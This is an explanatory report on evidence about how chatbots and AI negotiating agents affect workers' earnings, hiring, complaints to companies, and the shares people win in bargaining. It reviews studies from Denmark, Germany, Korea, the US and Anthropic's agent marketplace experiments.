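The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where the tax authorities keep monthly records of every employee's earnings and hours. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including customer support, software development, marketing, accounting and teaching. They matched the roughly 25,000 usable responses from each survey to the records. They then compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people in the same occupation who did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

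The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used records up to June 2024. Chatbot users earned about 7% more than non-users, but the gap predated ChatGPT. The two groups' earnings moved together after its release, and the results ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

This version also estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached them as higher earnings. The estimate came from a survey that asked workers how much time chatbots saved them, which averaged 2.8% of working hours, and whether chatbots had changed their earnings. On average, workers reported 0.03% to 0.07% more pay for each extra 1% of time they reported saving, with the higher figure coming from workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard advised caution because the pay records were too noisy to confirm an effect of that size.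 For comparison, they cited a Swedish study that put pass-through at 26% for productivity changes specific to one worker and 10% for changes specific to one firm.

In March 2026 Humlum and Vestergaard published a revision of their paper under a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), with records up to December 2024. It again finds no effect on earnings or hours, and rules out effects above 2%. In the revision, 97.7% of chatbot users said the tools had made no difference to their earnings, and the average change users perceived was between zero and 0.5%, depending on their occupation and their employer's policy. Those answers still imply a very low pass-through, but the revision drops the earlier 3–7% figure and does not replace it.

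Even with the 2% limit, workers could have received half of the average gain as pay. The average user in the revision saved about 3% of working hours. The records exclude a 3% rise in earnings, which would have meant that all of the saving turned into pay, but not a 1.5% rise. The stronger evidence comes from people who gained more. Workers who saved over an hour on each day they used a chatbot showed no detectable rise in earnings, and neither did people who used one every day.

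Rigid pay scales do not seem to explain the lack of a significant effect. The study found none among Danish teachers, nearly all of whom have their pay set by central agreements, or among software developers, nearly all of whom negotiate with their own firm. Most workers in these occupations renegotiate their pay every year. Pay also varied for other reasons, and the earnings of similar workers typically diverged by about 30 percentage points over the period.

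One explanation in the 2025 version is that it is awkward to ask for a raise because of a tool the manager has not approved. In the later survey, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer had neither encouraged it nor provided a tool or training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers whose employers did encourage chatbots had no more success getting raises.

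If chatbots made everyone in an occupation easier to replace, pay would fall for both users and non-users, and comparing them would not reveal the drop. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of such a drop. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. A large fall in what other firms would pay therefore seems unlikely up to the end of 2024, but the study does not cover the period since then.

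The work itself changed. Among users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks. Some had also taken on tasks that did not exist before, including supplying models with training material. Customer-support staff described feeding their company's chatbot new questions and answers from problems they had solved, and software developers described giving coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects. These workers do deliberately what the American support agents did in the ordinary course of their jobs. The earnings of people who reported new AI-related tasks rose no faster than anyone else's.

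### What employers plan and what workers take

A survey of German tax advisers gave some idea of what employers intend to do with the gain. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed the heads of tax practices between November 2024 and April 2025 and received 1,736 usable responses. They first asked what percentage of the core work in four jobs a computer could already do. Almost everyone guessed lower than the estimates of a German government research institute, which were 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. The researchers then showed the institute's figures to some respondents, chosen at random. Because of the random selection, differences in what the two groups expected afterwards can be attributed to the information.

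Respondents who saw the figures for all four jobs raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points. An increase of that size led them to expect more from the business, but they planned almost nothing extra for staff.

| Expected change over the coming years | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
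| Wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Costs | +1.7% | No clear effect |

These percentages do not directly give the workers' share, because one applies to revenue and the other to wages. If a practice has revenue of 1 million euros, about the median in the survey, and spends 400,000 of it on wages, an extra 1.6% of revenue is 16,000 euros and an extra 0.3% of wages is 1,200. Staff would then receive 7.5% of the additional revenue. They ought to have had some leverage, since in 2023 there were more than three and a half vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk.

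These are plans, and a practice that has trouble keeping its clerks may end up paying them more than it intended. The setting is also unusual because the government fixes the fees for many standard tax services. A practice that becomes more efficient mostly gains by serving more clients, since it can't easily undercut its rivals. Brüll and colleagues mention earlier research on German architects and engineers, whose fees were also fixed. When those fees unexpectedly rose by 10%, the owners' personal income rose by 8% and their employees' wages did not change. That gain did not come from technology, which suggests that owners in such professions tend to keep windfalls whatever their source.

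Workers in South Korea seem to have kept some of the gain as saved time, which pay records do not show. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI for work in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The survey also asked them to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. If people were using the saved time to do more, those who saved the most time should also have reported the largest increases in output, but the correlation between the two was only 0.008.

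Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent not working rose by 1.3 percentage points, and people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs even after accounting for changes in output. However, the leisure accounts for less than half of the time saved, so some of the gain went elsewhere. Both answers also came from people's memories, and errors in either would weaken the correlation. In the Danish survey, by contrast, fewer than 10% of users said they spent the time they saved on breaks or leisure. Workers may be reluctant to admit this in any survey, and Korean and Danish workplaces may differ.

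Leisure of this kind is a gain for the worker. If the support worker on 21 an hour does the same work in 3.8% less time, she earns 21.83 for each hour she actually works. But she keeps this gain only while her employer doesn't know about it or doesn't mind. A manager who learns how quickly she now works can raise the target. She also can't use the improvement to argue for higher pay without revealing it. Support staff whose software records every chat would find this gain much harder to keep than office workers who set their own pace.

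### Who gets hired

All of these studies follow people who already have jobs. The wage equation doesn't cover people whom employers decide not to hire, and there is some evidence that AI is leading employers to hire fewer young workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll provider, and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to their peers in less exposed occupations. Their August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap has opened mostly because companies have hired fewer young people, not because they have dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly changed.

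Novices often gain most from AI, but a tool that raises a newcomer's output may also let an experienced colleague do the newcomer's tasks herself. This could explain the declines in employment. The payroll data fit this explanation, because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

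The researchers call these findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates generative AI, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In the Danish records, employment among workers in their early twenties also fell in many exposed occupations, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. Young workers' share of these jobs had fallen by 0.6 percentage points by the end of 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that. Employers might still be holding back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, which a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss.

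Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in American unemployment figures for June, July and August 2026. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either. The two American studies can both be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed in the unemployment figures but is missing from the payrolls of exposed occupations. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise report that AI may be affecting the labour market through slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

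Slower hiring weakens new graduates' bargaining position even if pay has not yet changed. A graduate with only one offer can expect only low pay elsewhere, and an assistant that helps her word a request for a higher salary can't make up for the offers she did not get.

### Which firms gain

There is little direct evidence that employers have turned these gains into profit. The Danish company accounts that Humlum and Vestergaard could use stopped in 2022, and the German figures are expectations. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research showing that, after ChatGPT's release, share prices rose at firms whose staff did more of the work that chatbots can help with. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and investors can be wrong.

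The evidence on firm size covers who uses AI, not who profits from it. More than two-thirds of German tax practices with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of those with more than 11. In Denmark, large firms were no more likely than small ones to encourage chatbot use, but they were more likely to buy a business version. Firms that were already more productive were more likely to do both. If the gains follow use, they will tend to go to these more productive firms. Such firms could afford to pay more, but under the wage equation they have little reason to unless their staff have better offers elsewhere.

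### Ways the gain could still reach workers

Workers may gain more by changing jobs than by negotiating in the ones they have. By December 2024, Danish chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job per person. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. The wage equation would predict this if chatbots help workers qualify for jobs they could not do before, because that raises the pay available to them elsewhere.

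The 12-point figure probably overstates what the chatbots contributed. It compares people who changed occupation with all other workers, and people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving into occupations that pay more on average. Some people may also have started using a chatbot because they were new to the work. But users and non-users had been changing occupations at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were simply more inclined to move. The effect was strongest in IT support and, to a lesser extent, among office clerks, where newcomers need no licence and can often choose their own tools. It did not appear among teachers or accountants, whose jobs require years of formal training. Too few people moved to raise average earnings among users.

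Wages may still catch up later. Companies often spend years reorganising around a new technology before it shows up in their results, and employers in Denmark were still training staff and writing rules for chatbots when the study ended. But pay had not begun to move after two years, even among the earliest users, and base pay accounts for little of the adjustment in the American payroll data up to mid-2026. The German employers were looking several years ahead and still planned only slightly larger raises. Pay can also adjust downwards. In online freelance work, clients can change what they buy from one week to the next. A study that Humlum and Vestergaard cite found that demand there for services ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50% after its release, while demand for some other skills rose.

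Finally, customers may receive part of the gain. Suppose the support worker's employer faces strong competition and has to cut its prices by 10%. Her 39 units of output are now worth 35.1, and with pay elsewhere still at 18, her wage is 18 + 0.25 × 17.1 = 22.28. Of the extra 9, customers get 3.90, the employer 3.82 and the worker 1.28. Her pass-through falls from 25% to 14%, but the employer's gain also falls, from 6.75 to 3.82, so a low pass-through does not prove that employers are keeping the rest. If many firms cut their prices, workers also benefit as customers because their wages buy more. None of these studies measured what customers paid, and German tax practices, which charge fixed fees, could pass on little of their gain through lower prices.

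## Bargaining with an assistant as advisor

Pay records show how a negotiation ended but not what happened during it. Several recent experiments have followed people as they prepared or bargained with help from a language model. This help can improve a person's preparation, increase the surplus the two sides create, and raise that person's share of it. A larger surplus can leave the person with more money even if their share stays the same, but only a larger share means they have gained bargaining power.

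### Preparing for a negotiation

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a difficult negotiation. Each represented a fictional charity trying to get food into a refugee camp. The other side was the camp's commander, a militia member who wanted the food immediately, handed out by his own guards, with rations for his men as payment. The charity could give nothing to people linked to the militia and had to control who received the food. The facts were spread across 15 documents, some of which contradicted each other.

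Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people to four versions of the task. The first offered only the documents and a notepad, and the second added a chatbot with access to all the documents. In the third, a model had also filled in a worksheet based on one that professional negotiators use, with sections on each side's positions and motives, their common ground and a possible deal. In the fourth, the worksheet started empty and filled up as the person talked to the chatbot.

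Everyone then answered written questions without the documents, but with their notes, chats and worksheets still on screen. Two experienced humanitarian negotiators had listed the points a well-prepared person should cover, and the score was the percentage covered.

| Points covered (%) | No AI | Chatbot | Completed worksheet | Worksheet filled in by chatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26.5 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
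| Commander's aims | 27.3 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 35.0 |
| Common ground | 20.7 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.9 |
| Issues settled in the proposed deal | 32.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 45.3 |
| Charity's red lines | 15.3 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Commander's red lines | 15.7 | 13.0 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
| Risks to the proposed deal | 34.5 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 36.9 |

Taken together, the three AI versions raised coverage by 3.65 points (uncertainty range 1.25 to 6.05). The two worksheets scored 2.36 points higher than the plain chatbot. The best group covered only a third of what the professionals had listed.

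The clearest gains were in understanding what the commander wanted, what the sides had in common and which issues a deal had to settle. This understanding helps people find a deal both sides can accept, and so adds to the surplus. How the sides divide the surplus depends more on their limits, which in this case were red lines, the terms each side would refuse. AI users as a whole did not identify significantly more red lines for either side. People with the plain chatbot identified fewer of the commander's red lines than people with no AI, though that difference may be due to chance.

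AI also removed the advantage of experience. Participants rated their negotiating experience on a four-step scale, from none to frequent negotiation at work. Without AI, each step up added 2.62 points to the score. With any of the three versions of the AI, experience did not predict the score.

This is skill compression, but some of it may have come from experienced people doing worse with AI. On average AI added 3.65 points, and each extra step of experience reduced that gain by 4.33. By these estimates, the gain disappears for someone 0.84 steps above average, and the most experienced people would have covered more without AI. Ma and colleagues treat their analysis of experience as exploratory, so the point at which AI stops helping is very uncertain.

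In the chat logs, about 79% of those who used the plain chatbot asked it to summarise or explain the documents, and 41% asked for help with strategy or a possible deal. Across all three AI versions, users asked the AI to check, defend or correct a claim in only 2.4% of 2,992 messages, though novices who rarely notice a model's mistakes have the greatest need to ask for checks. Only one of the 481 people who used the assistant asked it to play the commander so they could rehearse. Experienced negotiators did not ask the chatbot for a wider range of analysis than novices did.

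The worksheet shaped what people thought about. It had no section for the risks to a deal, and coverage of risks did not improve. People with AI also felt less ownership of their preparation, rating it 5.1 to 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.9 without AI. That could matter in a live meeting, where a negotiator has to defend her proposals herself.

This experiment shows only better preparation, because nobody went on to negotiate. The researchers recruited participants through an online recruitment site and did not look for professional negotiators. The results include only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between versions, so the groups may have differed by the end. A language model graded the answers, after the researchers had tested its grading against that of the two professionals. AI users could also consult the AI's text while answering, so their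 scores partly reflect that text.

### When one side has a model and when both do

Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, tested whether better preparation leads to better deals. He describes the experiment in *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of his podcast, AI meets Negotiation Expertise. He had 120 experienced executives negotiate a simulated business deal. Some were trained to use ChatGPT for negotiation, then used it during an hour of preparation and could consult it once more during a three-minute break in the talks.

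When only the buyer had a model, buyers gained 48.2% more than the sellers they faced, which gave them 59.7% of the surplus. When only the seller had one, sellers gained 40.6% more than their buyers, which gave them 58.4%. The advantage went to whichever side had the model, so it can't have come from an easier role in the simulation. This is the most direct evidence here that an advisor can raise its user's share.

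When both sides had a model, their combined gains were 84.4% higher than those of pairs with no AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

Suppose a pair without AI creates a surplus of 100 and splits it evenly. If the total stays at 100 when only the buyer has a model, she gets about 60 and the seller about 40. If her model also helps them find a better deal worth 125, she gets about 75 and the seller still gets 50, so he loses nothing. The 48.2% figure fits both cases. With a model on each side and a total of 184, each gets about 92. On these assumptions, a buyer would do better if the seller also had a model, provided the two can create that much more value.

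That last condition is doubtful outside a simulation. Teachers often write practice negotiations to contain hidden trades, and a model that finds them can raise the total substantially. Negotiating the price of a used car offers far fewer such trades. The groups were also small. The 120 executives made 60 pairs, so if Rana divided them equally, each of the four arrangements had 15 pairs, and a few unusual deals could have changed an arrangement's average considerably.

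Rana thinks the total was larger because each side can use a model to work out in advance what the other might want, so they have less need to trust each other and share information. In another episode, *The Future of Negotiation*, he says that the sides shared less information, but he also reads out a summary of his paper that lists a 28.7% increase in information sharing when both sides had a model. If they did share more, the larger total may have come from people talking more openly. Rana also advises sales and procurement teams on using AI to prepare, so he has an interest in large effects.

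None of the participants were novices. A trained executive with an hour to prepare has a better idea of what to ask than a tenant who opens a chatbot after receiving a rent increase, and the experiment can't show whether the tenant would gain as much.

### Advisor, coach and delegate

A model can help during bargaining in three ways. As an advisor, it proposes moves for the user to accept, change or ignore. As a coach, it comments on a move the user has already drafted. As a delegate, it makes the move itself, without asking for approval at each step. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Choose Your Agent*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for each.

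The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour, so a player who cared little for red could gain by trading red chips for green with someone who preferred red. Players took turns proposing trades, and the game ended after nine turns. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, and players could ignore the AI on any turn. Opponents could not see who was using it.

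Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the maximum possible surplus that each group achieved. They compared these shares with an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI had reached 0.537.

| Kind of help | Offers made using AI | Change in group surplus | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 55% | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | 43% | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | 49% | +0.084 | 19% |

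The remaining players wanted no AI. Only the delegate produced a noticeable gain, about 16% over groups without AI. That gain is uncertain because it is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. The groups without AI also came from a separate study, so players were not randomly assigned to have AI or not.

Players passed up some good proposals. In the advisor games, trades that began with the AI's help created an average surplus of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed on their own. Yet players made almost half of their offers without asking the advisor. When they did ask, they changed its proposal 29% of the time, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of those who consulted the coach changed their offer after reading its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they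 kept their first decision 96% of the time, even when the coach disagreed.

People said they preferred the advisor partly because it let them keep control. On their own, they also tended to propose small, even swaps, which look fair but pass up larger gains. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such offers may be useful beyond a single game because they show goodwill to someone the player will meet again. For the same reason, a tenant who has to deal with her landlord for another year might sensibly turn down her assistant's toughest letter.

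Zhu and colleagues conclude that this filtering explains why the advisor did not help, but their own figures make that hard to accept as the whole explanation. Trades that began with AI-assisted offers were almost as valuable in the advisor games as in the delegate games (3.20 and 3.29), and about as common (158 and 160). Most of the difference came from trades that players proposed unaided, which were worth 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegates' bolder offers may have improved the other players' offers too, but then the equally good AI-assisted offers in the advisor games should have done the same. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger players may have preferred to play unaided when the only alternative was a delegate.

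The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took about 10 seconds to respond, which left them little time to read and judge its advice. A person bargaining by email has hours to do this.

At best, the experiment shows a larger total surplus. All three players had the same help, so it did not test a novice with an advisor against an expert without one. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer earned 0.218 of the maximum surplus, slightly more than the 0.201 earned by those who did, so the players who handed over their turns do not seem to have won a larger share.

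### Complaints to banks and lenders

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards people's complaints to financial companies and records their responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through software that detects AI-written text. The share that looked AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by March 2024. That is probably an undercount, because they included only complaints that the software scored at 99% or higher. Using a different method, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) estimates that 17.7% of the text in these complaints was written or heavily edited by AI by August 2024.

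After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief, such as money or a correction, in 49.3% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human-written. People who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also compared complainants using pre-ChatGPT data on how many households in their zip codes had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If they affect companies' decisions only through AI use, the differences in relief associated with them should be due to AI.

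The estimated effect of AI with this method was 6.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 4.9 to 8.9). The estimate relies on an assumption that nobody can fully test, and something else could have changed in those areas at the same time. However, the two features did not predict relief before ChatGPT existed.

The analysis also suggests that people who were otherwise less likely to win relief were more likely to use AI, which is why Shin and colleagues call the technology an equaliser. This evidence concerns who adopts AI, and does not show that weaker complainants gain more from it than stronger ones. If every user gains the same 6.9 points, the gap between the groups still narrows because weaker complainants are more likely to use it.

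In three further experiments, 1,010 people played the part of company staff handling complaints. They read complaints that contained the same facts but differed in clarity, coherence and professionalism. Complaints edited by a model were more likely to win relief. So an assistant can help by improving the wording, even when it adds no new information about the customer's rights.

This is a gain in the customer's share, because relief mostly moves value from the company to the customer. It is also the best evidence about novices, since most people who complain to a bank don't do so professionally. But the study counts any relief as a success, so it can't show whether AI helped people win larger amounts or only small concessions more often.

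The advantage may not have lasted. According to the CFPB (2026), complaints rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 6.6 million in 2025. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, found that three in five of the complaint texts from 2025 matched another word for word. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, reported that consumers had become steadily less likely to win relief. Companies may have stopped treating a well-written letter as a sign of a serious customer once everyone could produce one. They may also have been reacting to the large number of copied complaints, or to weaker pressure from the agency under new leadership. The figures can't separate these causes.

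### Tenants in court and buyers in a real market

A complaint handler can settle a case by reading one letter, but a tenant facing eviction has to meet deadlines, attend hearings and often argue against a lawyer. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles in 2023 nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer to the landlord's claim, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment.

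An assistant that explains a notice and drafts the answer won't necessarily help a tenant. Researchers in Arizona tried something similar without a chatbot, offering tenants a website where they could look up their case, explore possible defences, sign up for reminders, and download arguments and partly completed court papers. *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025) reports that this help left tenants worse off. A chatbot, unlike the website, can answer follow-up questions, but the result is a warning against assuming that more information always helps the weaker side.

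*The New Pro Se* estimates that 13.9% of the complaints people without lawyers have filed in American federal courts since generative AI arrived, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. Many of these cases are still pending, so it is too early to judge whether the drafting helped. The Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court are preparing trials of AI tools, including one that directs people to suitable legal help and another that helps court staff find legal errors before a default judgment.

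The most useful test of haggling over a price would use real buyers and real money. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a plan for such a test on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods. In the plan, 100 buyers would contact 2,000 sellers, with each contact randomly assigned to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What AI supplies | Who writes the messages |
|---|---|---|
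| 1 | Nothing | The buyer |
| 2 | Information | The buyer |
| 3 | Information and messages | AI, with no changes |
| 4 | Information and messages | AI, with the buyer's edits |

The main measures are whether the seller lowers the price and how large the discount is. Because the item is the same either way, a bigger discount would give the buyer a larger share, as long as sales did not fall through more often. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of information alone, and comparing the last two would show whether people make good proposals worse by editing them. The trial was due to end in May 2026, but the registry lists no results. Sellers on the same market may also have help. *FishBargain* (2025) describes a bargaining agent for Xianyu sellers who lack time or skill.

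### When the other side knows

The players in the chip game could not tell when an opponent was using AI, and the bank's staff saw only the customer's letter. People may respond differently when they know AI is involved. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divided 12 points. Any two could agree on a split that left out the third. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI. All the players were human and none knew their own label, so any difference between those labelled human and those labelled AI had to come from how the others treated them.

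In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers averaged 2.4 points to the opponent labelled AI and 3.3 to the one labelled human. Players labelled AI were also included in the final deal slightly less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms when they were included. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

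Half of the design tested whether it helps to say that an AI represents a person. Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that they acted on behalf of a human. The penalty was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The AI label might therefore cost the person it represents money, although the game was brief and real agents would bargain differently from people.

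Using an AI advisor is a milder case, because the opponent still deals with a person. *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026) tested this case by telling some negotiators that the other side had used AI for training or assistance. In the first experiment, people negotiated with each other in a laboratory. In the second, a larger online group negotiated with AI programs they believed were people.

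Knowing about the AI made no overall difference to the results. Women tended to get worse deals when they knew, while men's results stayed about the same. Bahmani had expected that knowing would make women worry about confirming the stereotype that they negotiate badly and make men feel their masculinity was threatened, but the data supported neither explanation. The gender difference also varied across the tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is real, a negotiator could get a larger share from some opponents just by mentioning AI, even if the AI had not improved their arguments.

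A tenant who tells her landlord that she checked the lease with ChatGPT is much like Bahmani's AI users, and on this evidence she probably loses nothing by telling him. If she has a program write to him under its own name, she is closer to the players labelled AI, and he may offer her less.

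## Letting an agent bargain for you

An agent can do the haggling that many novices dread. A first-time car buyer who uses one doesn't have to sit through an awkward silence or turn down a friendly salesman, and the agent haggles as calmly on her first purchase as on her tenth. Delegation can make up for her lack of nerve and technique, but experience can also help with the steps left to her, which are choosing an agent, telling it what she wants and judging the deal it brings back. Recent experiments suggest that people can lose money at each of these steps, often without knowing it.

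### A market of agents

Most tests of bargaining agents use imaginary goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Each employee got $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into standing instructions for their agent.

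The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging program, for a week. The software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in after trading began, and the agents never checked a deal with the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. They did not know which market was real or that the models differed until they had finished a survey.

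In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Because the same people offered the same things in all four markets, Anthropic could compare what one item fetched with different agents.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
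| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less |

The median price was $12, so each price effect was about a fifth of a typical sale. The effects nearly cancel when both sides have the same model, so the price depends mainly on how one side's agent compares with the other's. By these estimates, an item sold between two Opus agents costs only 23 cents more than the same item sold between two Haiku agents, but an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer gets $5.13 more for it than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer.

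The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed it at $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. With Opus, the ruby's seller gained from competition between buyers as well as from a higher opening price.

The price estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, part of the gap reflects that rather than its haggling. For the same item, buyers represented by Haiku paid $2.45 more than buyers represented by Opus. The gap in average prices is larger, with Opus sellers getting $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods.

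Anthropic notes that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which language models haggled as buyer and seller over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about model size. Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *The art of the automated negotiation*, also describes large differences in skill between agents.

### Losses that users do not notice

The people with Haiku agents got worse deals and mostly didn't seem to realise it. Employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. On a similar scale, satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, which could easily be chance.

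In the survey, people also saw what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

This is weaker evidence of blindness than it first appears. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to distinguish the result from chance, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected. An average fairness rating of 4 could also come from a mix of deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and deals that seemed unfair to the seller. Someone who is glad to be rid of an old bike may also not care much about a few dollars.

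Even so, these employees had far more information than a customer normally would, since they could compare four versions of their own results. A car buyer sees only one price. If her agent settles at 18,900 when a better one would have got 18,400, she can't tell from the deal that she paid 500 too much, and she may recommend the agent to her friends. A dealer with hundreds of sales a year can more easily learn which agents are good by trying one for a month and another the next, then comparing the averages.

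### What the agent has to guess

When one employee in Project Deal collected his purchases, he found that Claude had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Claude had accurately inferred his taste from a short interview but apparently had no information about what he owned.

Anthropic studied this problem more directly in a follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained with one another over who would get which book. Each employee also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how accurately the agent represented their taste.

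Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent put 61% of them, or about 27, in the same order as its person did. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

An agent that doesn't know the user's preferences does less harm when price is the only issue, because it can assume that a buyer wants to pay less. In a negotiation over a lease or a job, it has to know which terms the user would give up to get others. A first-time tenant may not think to mention the notice period or the cost of repairs, and an agent that knows only the rent she can afford may accept worse terms on these to get a lower rent.

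### Machine fluency

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write their own instructions, called a strategic playbook, for an AI agent that would negotiate the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. Each participant wrote one playbook for a buyer and one for a seller.

The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get the same car from a dealer for $22,000. The surplus was $4,000, and neither side got any of it if they failed to agree. Participants saw good and bad examples and could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting. Each person's bonus was the average of what their buyer and seller obtained, divided by 1,000, so splitting the surplus evenly in both roles would have earned $2. Because everyone had the same goal, differences in results could not come from some people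 wanting a quick or friendly sale. For comparison, other pairs of people negotiated over the same car in real time.

Even though the agents ran on the same technology, their results varied at least as widely as those of the human pairs. Imas and colleagues also pitted each agent against many opponents, which let them separate the effect of who wrote its instructions from chance in which opponents it faced. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information and code that the agents shared.

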